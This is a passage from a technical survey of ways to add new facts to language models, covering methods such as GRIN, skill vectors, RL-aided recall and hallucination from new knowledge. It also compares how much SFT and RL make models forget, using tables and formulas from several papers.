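| Self-Tuning (SFT) | 54.54 | 11.43 | 7.10 | 24.30 | 24.59 | 38.14 |
| Autonomous Learning (SFT and DPO) | 43.40 | 2.05 | 6.56 | 17.34 | 15.57 | 37.57 |
| GRIN with SFT in place of RL | 27.57 | 5.46 | 9.29 | 14.11 | 19.38 | 39.63 |
| GRIN with plain GRPO | 5.28 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 1.83 | 14.16 | 24.86 |
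| GRIN with importance weighting | 35.19 | 9.56 | 16.39 | 20.38 | 29.64 | 31.96 |
| GRIN | 52.49 | 21.16 | 31.69 | 35.11 | 43.65 | 24.05 |

Plain GRPO left the model worse on new facts than no training. One possible reason is that the graded reward gives credit for format and familiar wording, so training reinforced those instead of the facts. On COUNTER, plain GRPO suppressed the old beliefs almost as well as GRIN, but its accuracy was a third as high. A model can stop giving an outdated answer without learning the current one, so an update test should measure both.

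On BLANK, GRIN was slightly worse than the best SFT method at recalling single facts but did better on questions that combine facts or require inference. On COUNTER, it also led on single facts, scoring 54.64% against 36.43% for the version that used SFT instead of RL. The SFT methods stopped improving after about 15 passes through the data and were still well below GRIN after 50, so more computing doesn't explain its lead. The version with importance weighting reached 20.38% on new facts, so the useful gradient is weakened in practice but not completely cancelled.

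GRIN beat retrieval overall on COUNTER because it did better on inference questions and especially on questions that ask for several facts, where it scored 34.37% against 7.34%. The retrieval system fetched three passages per question, which was too few when the facts were on different pages. Retrieval did better on single facts, scoring 70.79% against GRIN's 54.64%, and it gave the old belief much less often. These results favour retrieval for a simple correction, such as the name of a new chief executive.

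GRIN's lead over SFT also shrank with Llama 3.2 3B, where it averaged 30.45% on COUNTER and Self-Tuning averaged 27.23%, a gap of 3 points instead of 19. Old beliefs resurfaced about equally often with both methods. All these results come from a single round of injection, so they don't show how much the model would forget over repeated rounds. Hou and colleagues set the KL penalty at 5, compared with 0.01 to 0.1 in ordinary preference tuning, because they saw large shifts in the weights early in training.

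### Preference tuning with documents

Autonomous Learning, which adds DPO to supervised training, was weaker than Self-Tuning on both sets of documents. Another method uses preferences more directly. Nie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Domain Knowledge for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, have the model answer each multiple-choice question twice, once with relevant passages in the prompt and once without. They treat the answer with passages, $y_w$, as the preferred one and the unaided answer, $y_l$, as the rejected one. Training then raises the probability

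$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_z+r_c-r_l-\gamma)}}$$

Here $r_z$ grows with the probability the model gives the passages, $r_c$ with the probability of the aided answer, and $r_l$ with the probability of the unaided one. The constant $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred side must exceed the other. The formula has the same form as the reward model in ordinary preference tuning, but its scores come from the model's own probabilities.

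Nie and colleagues call the method reinforcement learning from augmented generation, but no outside checker scores the answers, and the model "samples" by choosing the most probable of the listed options. They say the two answer terms guide the training but don't embed knowledge. The model learns the facts through $r_z$, which rewards it for predicting the passages, much as continued pre-training does. When the aided and unaided answers agree, training continues with $r_z$ alone.

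The method did well on 162 multiple-choice questions about events after the models' training data ended, such as the 2025 German election. The share of questions on which Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct option the highest probability rose from 30.2% to 54.9%, compared with 35.8% after continued pre-training followed by SFT. Qwen2 7B rose from 25.3% to 48.8% with the method and to 34.6% with continued pre-training and SFT. Choosing between given options is easier than producing an answer without them, so these scores aren't comparable with GRIN's.

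### Adding a skill learned on other documents

GRIN has to repeat its RL stage for every new batch of documents. Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, propose to run RL once and reuse the result. Their method, Parametric Skill Transfer, starts with a set of source documents. The trainer fine-tunes the model on them by SFT, then applies RL with questions about the same documents. By then the facts are in the weights, so some sampled answers are right and RL has something to reinforce. Subtracting the weights before RL from the weights after it gives a "skill vector":

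$$v_{\text{skill}}=\theta_S^{\text{rl}}-\theta_S^{\text{sft}}$$

To teach the model new documents, the trainer starts from the original model, fine-tunes it on them by SFT alone and adds the vector:

$$\theta_{\text{final}}=\theta_T^{\text{sft}}+\lambda\,v_{\text{skill}}$$

The subscripts $S$ and $T$ mark the source and target documents, and $\lambda$ scales the vector. Tang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 throughout. They usually extract the vector in two rounds on different source documents, adding the first round's vector before RL begins in the second. In a test with short passages, two rounds of 50 gave 56.9% accuracy, while one round of 100 gave 49.9%. Changing the documents probably keeps the vector from storing facts about any one set.

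The idea came from Tang and colleagues, who trained a model on five long documents by SFT and then by RL, and compared the weight changes from the two stages. They measured the cosine similarity of the changes in every layer, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for changes at right angles. Nearly all the values were close to 0, and they conclude that knowledge and the skill of using it occupy separate parts of the weight space. The low values alone are weak evidence, because two unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Their comparison with two separate SFT runs, whose changes were clearly correlated, is more informative.

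Their own experiments also show that the two kinds of training interfere with each other. On ten long documents, adding the vector after SFT gave 44.6% accuracy, while adding it before SFT gave 36.5%. The order would make no difference if SFT produced the same change from either starting point. Fine-tuning the RL-trained source model directly on the new documents gave 30.3%, slightly worse than the 32.9% from SFT with no vector. An update that combines new facts with an RL-trained skill should therefore add the facts first.

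In the main tests, the model had to answer questions about passages without having them in its prompt. With a single passage, SFT on the text and synthetic data derived from it reached 39.7% accuracy, and adding the skill vector raised this to 56.9%. The gain shrank to 8.1 points with 200 passages and 5.8 with 2,067. At those sizes, SFT on synthetic data written by GPT-4.1, a stronger model, was as good or slightly better. On documents averaging more than 21,000 tokens, the vector raised accuracy from 30.1% to 38.1%.

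Another test required the model to use software tools from memory, given only their names. A vector from RL on film-lookup tools raised the average success rate on 20 other categories of tools from 21.9% to 32.2%, with gains in every category. Reusing a vector also takes little compute. On the long documents, 100 steps of RL on the target material reached 46.2%, just above the vector's 44.6%, but took 91 minutes per document on eight GPUs. All the experiments used 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models.

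### RL and recall of knowledge the model already holds

The skill vector comes from documents unrelated to the ones in the test, so it can't contain the answers. It must instead help the model make better use of facts that SFT has put into the weights. RL seems to do the same for facts from pre-training.

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, separated recall from learning. They took questions about people, places and works that Qwen3 models failed to answer in three attempts, and counted how often each question's subject and answer appear together in large text collections. They trained the models on questions whose subject and answer never appeared together, since the models probably didn't know those facts. They then tested them on questions whose subject and answer often appeared together, which covered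 facts the models had probably read but could not produce. The training and test questions involved different kinds of relation.

After RL on the unknown facts, Qwen3-8B correctly answered 10.1% of the test questions, up from 0%, and a 30-billion-parameter model correctly answered 7.05%. SFT on the same training questions gave 0.96% and 0.64%. Some gain from zero is expected because a model may get a question right on the fourth try after failing three times, but the low SFT scores suggest that this effect is small. RL can only have worked if some sampled answers were right, which presumably happened because a model can sometimes guess a country or a profession.

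Zhang and colleagues then varied the training on the 8-billion-parameter model to find the cause.

| Training | Source of the answers | Accuracy on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Supplied correct answers | 0.96% |
| SFT on the model's correct answers | Sampled once, before training | 2.40% |
| SFT on the model's correct answers | Sampled again for every batch | 9.62% |
| GRPO | Sampled once, before training | 3.37% |
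| GRPO | Sampled again after every pass | 7.69% |
| GRPO | Sampled again before every update | 10.1% |

Fresh samples account for most of the improvement. SFT on correct fresh samples did about as well as full GRPO, so penalising wrong answers contributed little. The model seems to learn ways of searching its memory by repeatedly trying them and keeping those that succeed.

Medical billing codes show how a model can search for a fact it already stores. Asked about code 57.95, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning recalled the chapter, then the group of codes, then the procedure, replacement of a urinary catheter. A model without that training tended to guess directly. When Zhang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3 to work through the hierarchy in the same way, its gap with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell from 23.7 points to 7.5, which means the missing answers were largely in its weights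 already. Comparisons between released models can't isolate the effect of RL, though, because the models also differ in other training.

RL may also help without visibly changing how a model reasons. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B on trivia questions, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on new trivia questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, compared with 63.8% after SFT on the model's own correct reasoning. Accuracy rose by 27 points under a stricter measure that requires the exact wording, but much of that larger gain probably came from changes in answer format. The trained model often gave the right answer earlier in its reasoning instead of reasoning more deeply. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) also reports gains in factual knowledge from GRPO with a reward of 0 or 1, using the same training settings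 for every model and dataset.

The improvement depends on how much factual knowledge is already stored in the model's weights. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the score of Ma and Hewitt's model rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. RL can help a model retrieve a fact that is weakly stored in its weights, but Marchetti's appointment is not stored there at all.

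### What makes a fact usable after SFT

All the successful methods above take their facts from a written text or answer, so the form of the training data matters. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) studied its effect in about 4,000 fine-tuning experiments on Google's Gemini 1.5 models. They first compared two extreme cases. Models fine-tuned on 259 Wikipedia articles about sport and weather in 2024, after the models' training data ended, correctly answered only 11% of questions about them. When models were instead fine-tuned to write in one of ten tones, a judge matched 96.3% of their responses to the right tone.

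People often take this contrast to mean that fine-tuning can teach style but not knowledge. Zhao and colleagues examined the contrast by changing one feature at a time. They gave each fact roughly 10,000 characters of training data in every format, and kept only test tasks that the model could reliably solve when its prompt included the relevant information.

The format of the training text had a large effect. Question-and-answer pairs worked best on almost every test, and encyclopedia-style articles were among the worst. Models trained on question-and-answer pairs even beat models trained on articles at filling in a missing sentence in an article. Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, found a similar pattern when they taught models the same facts through different exercises. Models retained 48% of the facts after answering questions or filling in blanks,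 20% after converting text into a structured data format and 17% after translating it. One likely reason is that a model can translate by copying from the prompt but has to answer a question from memory.

Numbers were harder for the models to learn than categories, such as which museum exhibited a fossil. The models usually got the rough size right but the exact figure wrong, answering 912 donors, for example, when the correct number was 578. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the amount of training data rose in proportion. It made little difference whether the facts were about a real person, an invented one or the model's own persona.

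A model that could state a new fact when asked often failed to use it as a step in a longer argument. Training on worked examples of such reasoning helped only partly, and it made the model worse at answering direct questions. GRIN's RL stage reduces this weakness in reasoning, although its score of 31.69% on inference questions is still low.

For the Halden update, Zhao's results suggest writing many questions about Marchetti rather than training on the press release. Her name should be easier to learn than her salary. If users will ask questions that depend indirectly on the appointment, such as who would sign a contract for the company, the training set needs questions like these too.

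### New facts and hallucination

Training a model on new facts can make it worse at recalling facts it already knew. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test of the long-standing suspicion that training a model to state things it doesn't know teaches it to make things up in general. They counted a wrong answer as a hallucination when the model should have been able to answer the question from its earlier knowledge.

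The researchers first sorted facts by how reliably Google's PaLM 2-S model answered questions about them correctly. They gave it each question with ten different sets of example questions, and for each set they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. They labelled a fact unknown if the right answer never appeared, and highly known if the most probable answer was right with all ten sets. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

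The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and its accuracy on other questions fell as it learned them. A straight line described the relationship well:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. For a training set that is half known and half unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% if the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% once it has learned them all. Stopping training at the best point therefore avoided the harm mainly because the model had not yet learned most of the new facts, so it doesn't help someone who wants to add those facts.

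After long training on unknown facts alone, accuracy on highly known facts was 55.8%, compared with 95.6% when training was stopped at the best point. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that models acquire most of their knowledge in pre-training, and that fine-tuning teaches them to use it.

Later tests confirm the effect but suggest a different cause. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy stayed steady when they left the unknown facts out.

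The researchers then tested whether the forgetting came from a general habit of guessing, a lack of storage space, or interference between similar facts. They taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes as names. The model learned both kinds fully. After it learned a million new facts, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the invented names were realistic and by no more than 4 when they were codes. Guessing or a lack of space should have done similar damage in both cases, so the difference points to interference.

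Their account of the interference treats the model's memory as a table that links an internal representation of each subject, $k$, to a direction for its answer, $u$. When the model takes one training step on a new subject $j$ with answer $a$, its score for any answer $y$ to a question about an old subject $h$ changes by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_a-\bar u\rangle\cdot\langle k_j,k_h\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\bar u$ is the average of the answer directions weighted by the model's current expectations, and the angle brackets denote the overlap between two directions. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, because the model represents the two names similarly. A random code has little overlap with Milan, so the second factor is small. When Kaplan and colleagues made the invented names gradually less realistic, the damage from teaching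 10,000 facts fell from 10.3 points to 7.2, 3.8 and 2.1. By this reasoning, an update about Halden is most likely to damage what the model knows about similar companies.

Kaplan and colleagues prevented most of the damage. They fine-tuned the model briefly on known facts, saved a copy, and then penalised later training for moving the model's token probabilities away from the copy's. Accuracy on known facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts as it did without the penalty. The saved copy is given no extra information, unlike the teacher in self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which is the same model shown an example answer. Penalising changes to the weights worked much less well.

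It is unclear whether GRIN avoids this side effect, because Hou and colleagues did not report how well the model still answered questions unrelated to the new documents. GRIN's SFT stage teaches the model many facts it did not know, but the strong KL penalty in its RL stage may offer some protection.

When an update should change only behaviour, the trainer can avoid teaching new facts. Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. The model learned the question format but only 1% of the unknown facts, and its accuracy on other facts it already knew stayed at 93%. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues instead changed the training data in *Stick to What You Know* (2026). In their most effective variant, they rewrote each example answer to keep only the claims that the original model could recall consistently. Two small open models trained this way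 made fewer false statements and largely kept their general abilities.

An update that has to add new facts can include known facts of the same kind to limit the loss of existing knowledge. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained models on invented people with four attributes, including university and year of birth. When every example of one attribute was new, accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half. Even a few new facts did severe harm if the training set contained no known facts of the same kind. When known examples were included, accuracy declined gradually until new facts dominated.

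Dang and colleagues link the errors to attention. After training on new facts, the model's attention to the person's name fell, and it relied more on the surrounding words of the question. Including a few known facts near the end of training restored much of the lost attention and reduced the errors. A training set made up only of newly appointed chief executives would therefore be risky. The trainer should add some long-serving ones whom the model already names correctly, and keep some of them for the final steps.

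## Whether reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning

Between July and October 2025, three research groups trained the same language models by SFT and by RL, then compared how much each method damaged the models' other abilities. All three found that RL did far less damage. In 2026 a fourth group repeated some of the SFT runs with smaller training steps, and most of the damage disappeared.

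### The comparisons of 2025

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, taught one model seven tasks in turn, without going back to earlier ones. The model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, takes in both images and text. The tasks included school science questions, text in photographs, geometry problems and medical images. To put a number on forgetting, they used

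$$\mathrm{FM}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big(P_{T,i}-P_i^{*}\big)$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks, $P_{T,i}$ is the accuracy on task $i$ at the end of the whole sequence, and $P_i^{*}$ is the best accuracy the model reached on that task after learning it. A score of zero means that it lost nothing. Prior-task drop compares a model with its state before training, whereas this measure compares it with its own peak.

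SFT scored −10.4 points and GRPO −2.3. On the science questions, accuracy fell from a peak of 95.2% to 76.1% by the end under SFT, and from 95.6% to 93.0% under GRPO.

Lai and colleagues also tested abilities that the seven tasks did not teach. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the original model scored 47.5% when told to reason before answering. It scored 48.3% after GRPO and 30.6% after SFT. Some of the drop after SFT looks like a lost habit of reasoning, because telling the model to reason added 7.5 points to its score before training but only 0.5 points after SFT. SFT on all seven tasks at once still left the score at 33.2%, so learning them in sequence was not the main cause of the drop.

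The gap also appeared in a text-only model that learned arithmetic word problems and medical exam questions. Depending on the order of the two tasks, SFT lost 10.4 or 8.7 points and GRPO lost 1.8 or 1.2.

In these experiments, training with ReMax, a different RL algorithm, lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by 12.1 points. RL also improved the model less than SFT did where the original model was weakest. On the medical images, accuracy rose from 21.8% to 62.2% with SFT but only to 41.3% with GRPO.

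A more serious doubt concerns the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Lai and colleagues used $10^{-5}$ for SFT and $10^{-6}$ for RL. Because they used only one rate for each method, it is hard to tell whether SFT forgets more or whether its learning rate was too high in this run. Using the same rate for both would not have made the steps equal, because the two losses differ.

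Shenfeld and colleagues reduced this problem by trying many settings. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools. For SFT, they varied the learning rate, its schedule, the number of passes through the data and the batch size (the number of examples used in each training step). Their grid allowed 80 combinations for SFT and 10 for RL. They kept the models within two points of the best trade-off between new and old abilities and fitted a curve to each method's results.

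The SFT answers came from stronger models, DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. The RL runs used a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty.

As RL raised accuracy on the new task, the average score on six older tests barely changed. SFT lowered that average as it raised accuracy on the new task. In mathematics, even a small gain came with a sharp fall in scores on the older tests. In chemistry and tool use, those scores held up better at first but fell quickly as SFT approached its highest accuracy on the new task. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated SFT on chemistry with 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, the larger models started from higher scores but showed the same trade-off.

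Chen and colleagues tested four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model learned to follow explicit instructions (IFEval), answer multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) or combine given numbers into an equation with a given result (Countdown). A 70-billion-parameter Llama model generated the SFT answers, and the researchers discarded the wrong ones. The table shows new-task gain and prior-task drop for the two larger models in percentage points, with a negative drop meaning an improvement.

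| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

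The largest loss came from training Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU with SFT, which gained 11.1 points on MMLU but lost 38.5 elsewhere. GRPO gained 14.6 points on MMLU and lost nothing. SFT gained more than GRPO on instruction following in both models. GRPO's largest drop across all four models and three tasks was 3.4 points.

SFT also harmed ordinary conversation. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies to GPT-4's, Llama 3.1 8B scored 41.6% before training on Countdown. After training, it scored 42.0% with RL and 0.0% with SFT. A model that had only lost some knowledge would still win occasionally, so the zero suggests that the SFT model had stopped writing normal replies.

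Chen and colleagues tested whether a lower learning rate would let SFT learn a new task with less forgetting. They trained a model on its own correct answers at rates of $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-5}$. The lower rate reduced forgetting, but the model did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten passes through the data instead of two. They concluded that SFT typically needs a high rate to learn well and often forgets a great deal as a result. But they tried only these two rates, which differ by a factor of ten.

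### Smaller steps with similar gains

A month earlier, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) had reached a more favourable conclusion about SFT in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*. They trained three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters to calculate clinical scores from patient notes. At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, the models averaged 55.8% on the new task and 38.1% on general tests of instruction following, school mathematics and programming. At $10^{-6}$, their average was 2.4 points lower on the new task, at 53.4%, but 31.1 points higher on the general tests, at 69.2%.

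*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a similar result for a model trained on mathematics. Lowering the SFT learning rate from $2\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ reduced the score on each of two sets of competition problems by less than a point. The IFEval score was 73.9% before training, 68.9% after training at the lower rate and 54.4% after training at the higher one.

Lin and colleagues offer a partial explanation in the form of an upper bound. Suppose the trainer wants to lower the loss on the new task by a fixed amount $\Delta$. Under their assumptions, the loss on general text then rises by at most

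$$k_1\,\Delta+k_2\,\Delta^{2}\,\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of each step, measured by how far it moves the model's probabilities, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first alone, so they may reduce forgetting without removing it. The formula limits the worst case and does not predict what will happen in a given run.

In the same analysis, the largest safe step size is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the average number of tokens per training example to which the model assigns very low probability. This is consistent with another of the paper's experiments, in which models learned to classify how well a product matched a shopper's search. Models trained on labels alone could safely use a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, while models trained on labels with written reasoning needed a lower one.

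Lin and colleagues also tried giving improbable tokens less weight in the loss. Each token's weight is $p^{1/\tau}$, where $p$ is the probability the model currently gives it and $\tau$ controls the strength of the weighting. At the higher learning rate, this raised the average on general tests from 38.1% to 50.2% and lowered the score on the new task by 1.7 points. Lowering the learning rate preserved much more of the general performance. The weighting also suits factual updates poorly, because the improbable tokens are often the new facts, and a name such as Marchetti's would get very little weight at the start of training.

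In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) used these findings to challenge the 2025 comparisons directly. In one test, they trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. They ran SFT with two settings and also ran SDFT, the on-policy method in which the same model acts as the teacher when shown an example answer. The scores are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Training | Learning rate, batch size | Tool use | Average of six older tests | Instruction following | Programming |
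|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.24 | 64.97 | 73.26 | 64.02 |
| SFT | $5\times10^{-5}$, 64 | 67.35 | 54.26 | 40.05 | 47.36 |
| SFT | $10^{-5}$, 16 | 66.32 | 63.54 | 69.86 | 61.18 |
| SDFT | $10^{-5}$, 64 | 67.35 | 64.39 | 69.11 | 65.44 |

The gentler SFT run gained 1.03 points less on tool use, a difference of one question on the 97-question test, but retained 9.27 points more on the older tests. A trainer who looked only at tool use would have picked the harsher setting, which lowered the model's instruction-following score by 33 points.

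The small batches help because they allow more steps. Two passes through the 4,046 training examples give about 126 steps with batches of 64 and about 506 with batches of 16. Many small steps can add up to the same learning as a few large ones. Extra passes were less useful in the chemistry experiments, where a third pass at a low learning rate added a little new-task accuracy, but not as much as two passes at a higher rate.

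Joshi and colleagues found the same effect when they taught a model chemistry and then tool use. With a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ in both stages, the model scored 64.26% on tool use but lost much of its chemistry. When they changed only the second stage, to a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 16, the model learned tool use and kept its chemistry about as well as with SDFT.

A lower learning rate can also make forgetting worse. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that one pass through worked reasoning data at $5\times10^{-5}$ lowered Qwen3-14B-Base's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 64.2% to 54.3%. At $10^{-5}$ the score fell to 40.5%, and the model also learned less competition mathematics. A second pass at the lower rate produced most of the mathematics gain but restored hardly any of the instruction following. Perhaps the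 smaller steps had left the model partway through a change in how it writes. This was a base model, not yet trained as an assistant, so the result may not carry over to a deployed one.

Safe learning rates don't transfer between experiments either. The rate that did severe damage in Lin's experiments, $5\times10^{-6}$, is the lowest that Joshi and colleagues tried on their 7-billion-parameter model. A trainer therefore has to test several rates on the model and data at hand.

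### Retuned SFT compared with GRPO

Joshi and colleagues reran four of Chen's comparisons to test whether better settings could close the gap between SFT and RL. Chen's paper lists a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ for the 8-billion-parameter model, but the training script released with it uses $5\times10^{-5}$ for SFT. Joshi and colleagues followed the script and obtained similarly heavy forgetting. When they ran SFT on IFEval at the lower rate, with smaller batches, the model lost only 1.6 points, so Chen and colleagues probably used the script's rate for their published results.

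They then changed only SFT's learning rate and batch size. Each cell in the table gives the gain on the new task, followed by the drop on five other tests.

| Model and new task | SFT with the script's rate | Retuned SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 9.34 / 33.00 | 12.13 / −0.55 | 11.95 / 1.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 22.56 / 25.92 | 18.16 / 1.60 | 21.39 / 1.97 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 4.32 / 24.00 | 6.23 / 2.72 | 8.65 / 0.09 |
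| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 26.25 / 20.77 | 24.61 / 3.88 | 21.60 / 0.26 |

In Chen's worst case, the 8-billion-parameter model on MMLU, retuned SFT matched GRPO's gain without measurably harming the model's other abilities. The original setting was a bad one, since the model learned less and forgot far more with it. Retuning also removed most of the forgetting in the other three cases.

GRPO still came out slightly ahead overall. Its gain minus its drop was higher by about 3 points on IFEval with the larger model, and by 5 points on MMLU and 0.6 points on IFEval with the smaller one. Joshi and colleagues also ran GRPO with only one setting in each case, so it might have improved with tuning too. They acknowledge that GRPO remains stronger in some of these cases.

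They left out Countdown because the released SFT examples contain no reasoning. In Chen's RL runs, the model could work through each puzzle before answering. This mismatch probably explains part of the large gap on Countdown, including the AlpacaEval score of zero, since a model trained on bare equations may learn to skip explanations on other tasks too. The Countdown results are therefore weak evidence about SFT in general.

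The reruns do not settle the disagreement with Shenfeld and colleagues. Shenfeld's grid for the 3-billion-parameter model already included learning rates of $10^{-5}$ and $3\times10^{-5}$ with batches of 16, the settings that later worked well for Joshi and colleagues on tool use and chemistry. So Shenfeld's SFT models can't have forgotten so much only because gentle settings were never tried. The two studies used models of different sizes, and their example answers may have differed too. Joshi and colleagues did not rerun the RL experiments. They also had trouble reproducing the amount of SFT forgetting reported in the paper that introduced SDFT, which Shenfeld also led, and could not find the reason.

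### Choosing settings by gain minus drop

Trainers usually pick the settings that do best on the new task. Joshi and colleagues propose picking the settings with the highest value of

$$\mathcal{U}=\Delta_g-\Delta_d$$

where $\Delta_g$ is the new-task gain and $\Delta_d$ the prior-task drop. They measure both on validation questions, choose the settings and then report results on separate test questions. The tool-use test was too small to split, so there they used the same questions for both purposes.

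They applied the rule to SFT and SDFT with Qwen2.5-7B on three tasks: chemistry, tool use and the Multistate Bar Examination, a multiple-choice law exam. They measured the drop across nine abilities, including programming, general knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests. For SFT they tried 21 combinations of seven learning rates and three batch sizes. For SDFT they tried 42, because it also has a setting for how quickly the teacher follows the student.

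| New task | SFT gain | SFT drop | SDFT gain | SDFT drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

On chemistry and tool use, well-tuned SFT was about as good as SDFT. On the bar exam, SDFT learned more and forgot about half as much. The pattern was similar with a 14-billion-parameter model, where SFT gained 19.9 points on the bar exam and lost 5.3 to forgetting, while SDFT gained 24.6 and lost 3.0.

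SDFT's settings also needed careful selection. When Joshi and colleagues chose the chemistry settings by new-task accuracy alone, SFT gained another 2.2 points on the new task but lost another 7.1 on earlier abilities, and SDFT lost another 3.2. But SDFT had a wider range of learning rates between mild forgetting, which they define as a drop of more than 2 points, and catastrophic forgetting, a drop of more than 12. It also usually caused less forgetting than SFT at the highest rates. SDFT used about 1.9 times as much compute as SFT for training alone, and 1.3 times as much when testing is included.

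The rule can favor a setting that does serious damage to one ability, which matters for deployed models. It averages the drop over nine abilities, so a nine-point fall in one of them cancels out just one point of gain on the new task. The chosen SFT setting for chemistry had an average drop of 1.4 points, but instruction following fell by 9 points, partly offset by a rise of nearly 6 in programming. On the bar exam, the best SFT setting lowered mathematics by 19 points and instruction following by 23, losses that few developers would accept in a model they release.

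Joshi and colleagues also tested a stricter rule, which takes the largest gain among settings that keep the drop within a fixed limit. With a limit of 3 points, SFT gained 7.3 points on the bar exam and SDFT gained 18.5. The methods were nearly equal on the other two tasks. A developer could also set separate limits for abilities that must not deteriorate, such as refusing harmful requests.

Training and testing 21 versions of a model takes a lot of compute, so the researchers designed a shorter search. It starts with the smallest batch size, 16, and the middle learning rate. If the average drop is more than 2 points, the trainer moves to the middle of the lower rates. Otherwise, the trainer moves to the middle of the higher ones. Halving the list each time covers seven rates in three runs. The trainer then takes the run with the highest $\mathcal{U}$ and repeats it with the next larger batch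 size. If the score improves, the search over learning rates starts again at that size. Otherwise, it ends.

For tool use, the search would begin at $3\times10^{-5}$, move down to $10^{-5}$ and then up to $2\times10^{-5}$, the best setting in the full set. A fourth run with batches of 32 would bring no improvement, so the search would stop after four runs instead of 21. It also found the best setting for chemistry, but on the bar exam its choice scored 2.72 points below the best. The best setting for the bar exam had a drop of 9.9 points, and a search that turns back at a drop of 2 points is unlikely to reach it. A developer who wants to limit forgetting might well prefer the search's choice.

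Joshi and colleagues checked the search against results they already had, from the same three tasks that had led them to favour low learning rates and small batches. The search still needs testing on new tasks and other model families.

They also looked for a way to measure the drop with fewer tests. Scores on most of the nine abilities rose and fell together, so a few tests might stand in for all of them. On the chemistry results, 23 of the 84 possible sets of three tests led to the same choice of settings as all nine. Of these, they picked the set with a mathematics test, a test of refusing harmful requests, and MMLU. On tool use and the bar exam, these three tests also led to the same choices as all nine, for both SFT and SDFT.

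Detecting forgetting from the training run itself would save the work of testing old abilities. Joshi and colleagues tracked how far the weights moved and how the loss on the new task fell, but neither measure clearly separated the runs that forgot catastrophically from those that did not. Stopping training early would not solve the problem either, because in their aggressive runs the severe forgetting began early.

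### Written answers suffer more than multiple choice

At the highest learning rate in these experiments, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests where the model writes its own answer, such as a program, a solution to a mathematics problem or a reply to a harmful request, but by 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests. The gap appeared with both SFT and SDFT and on all three new tasks.

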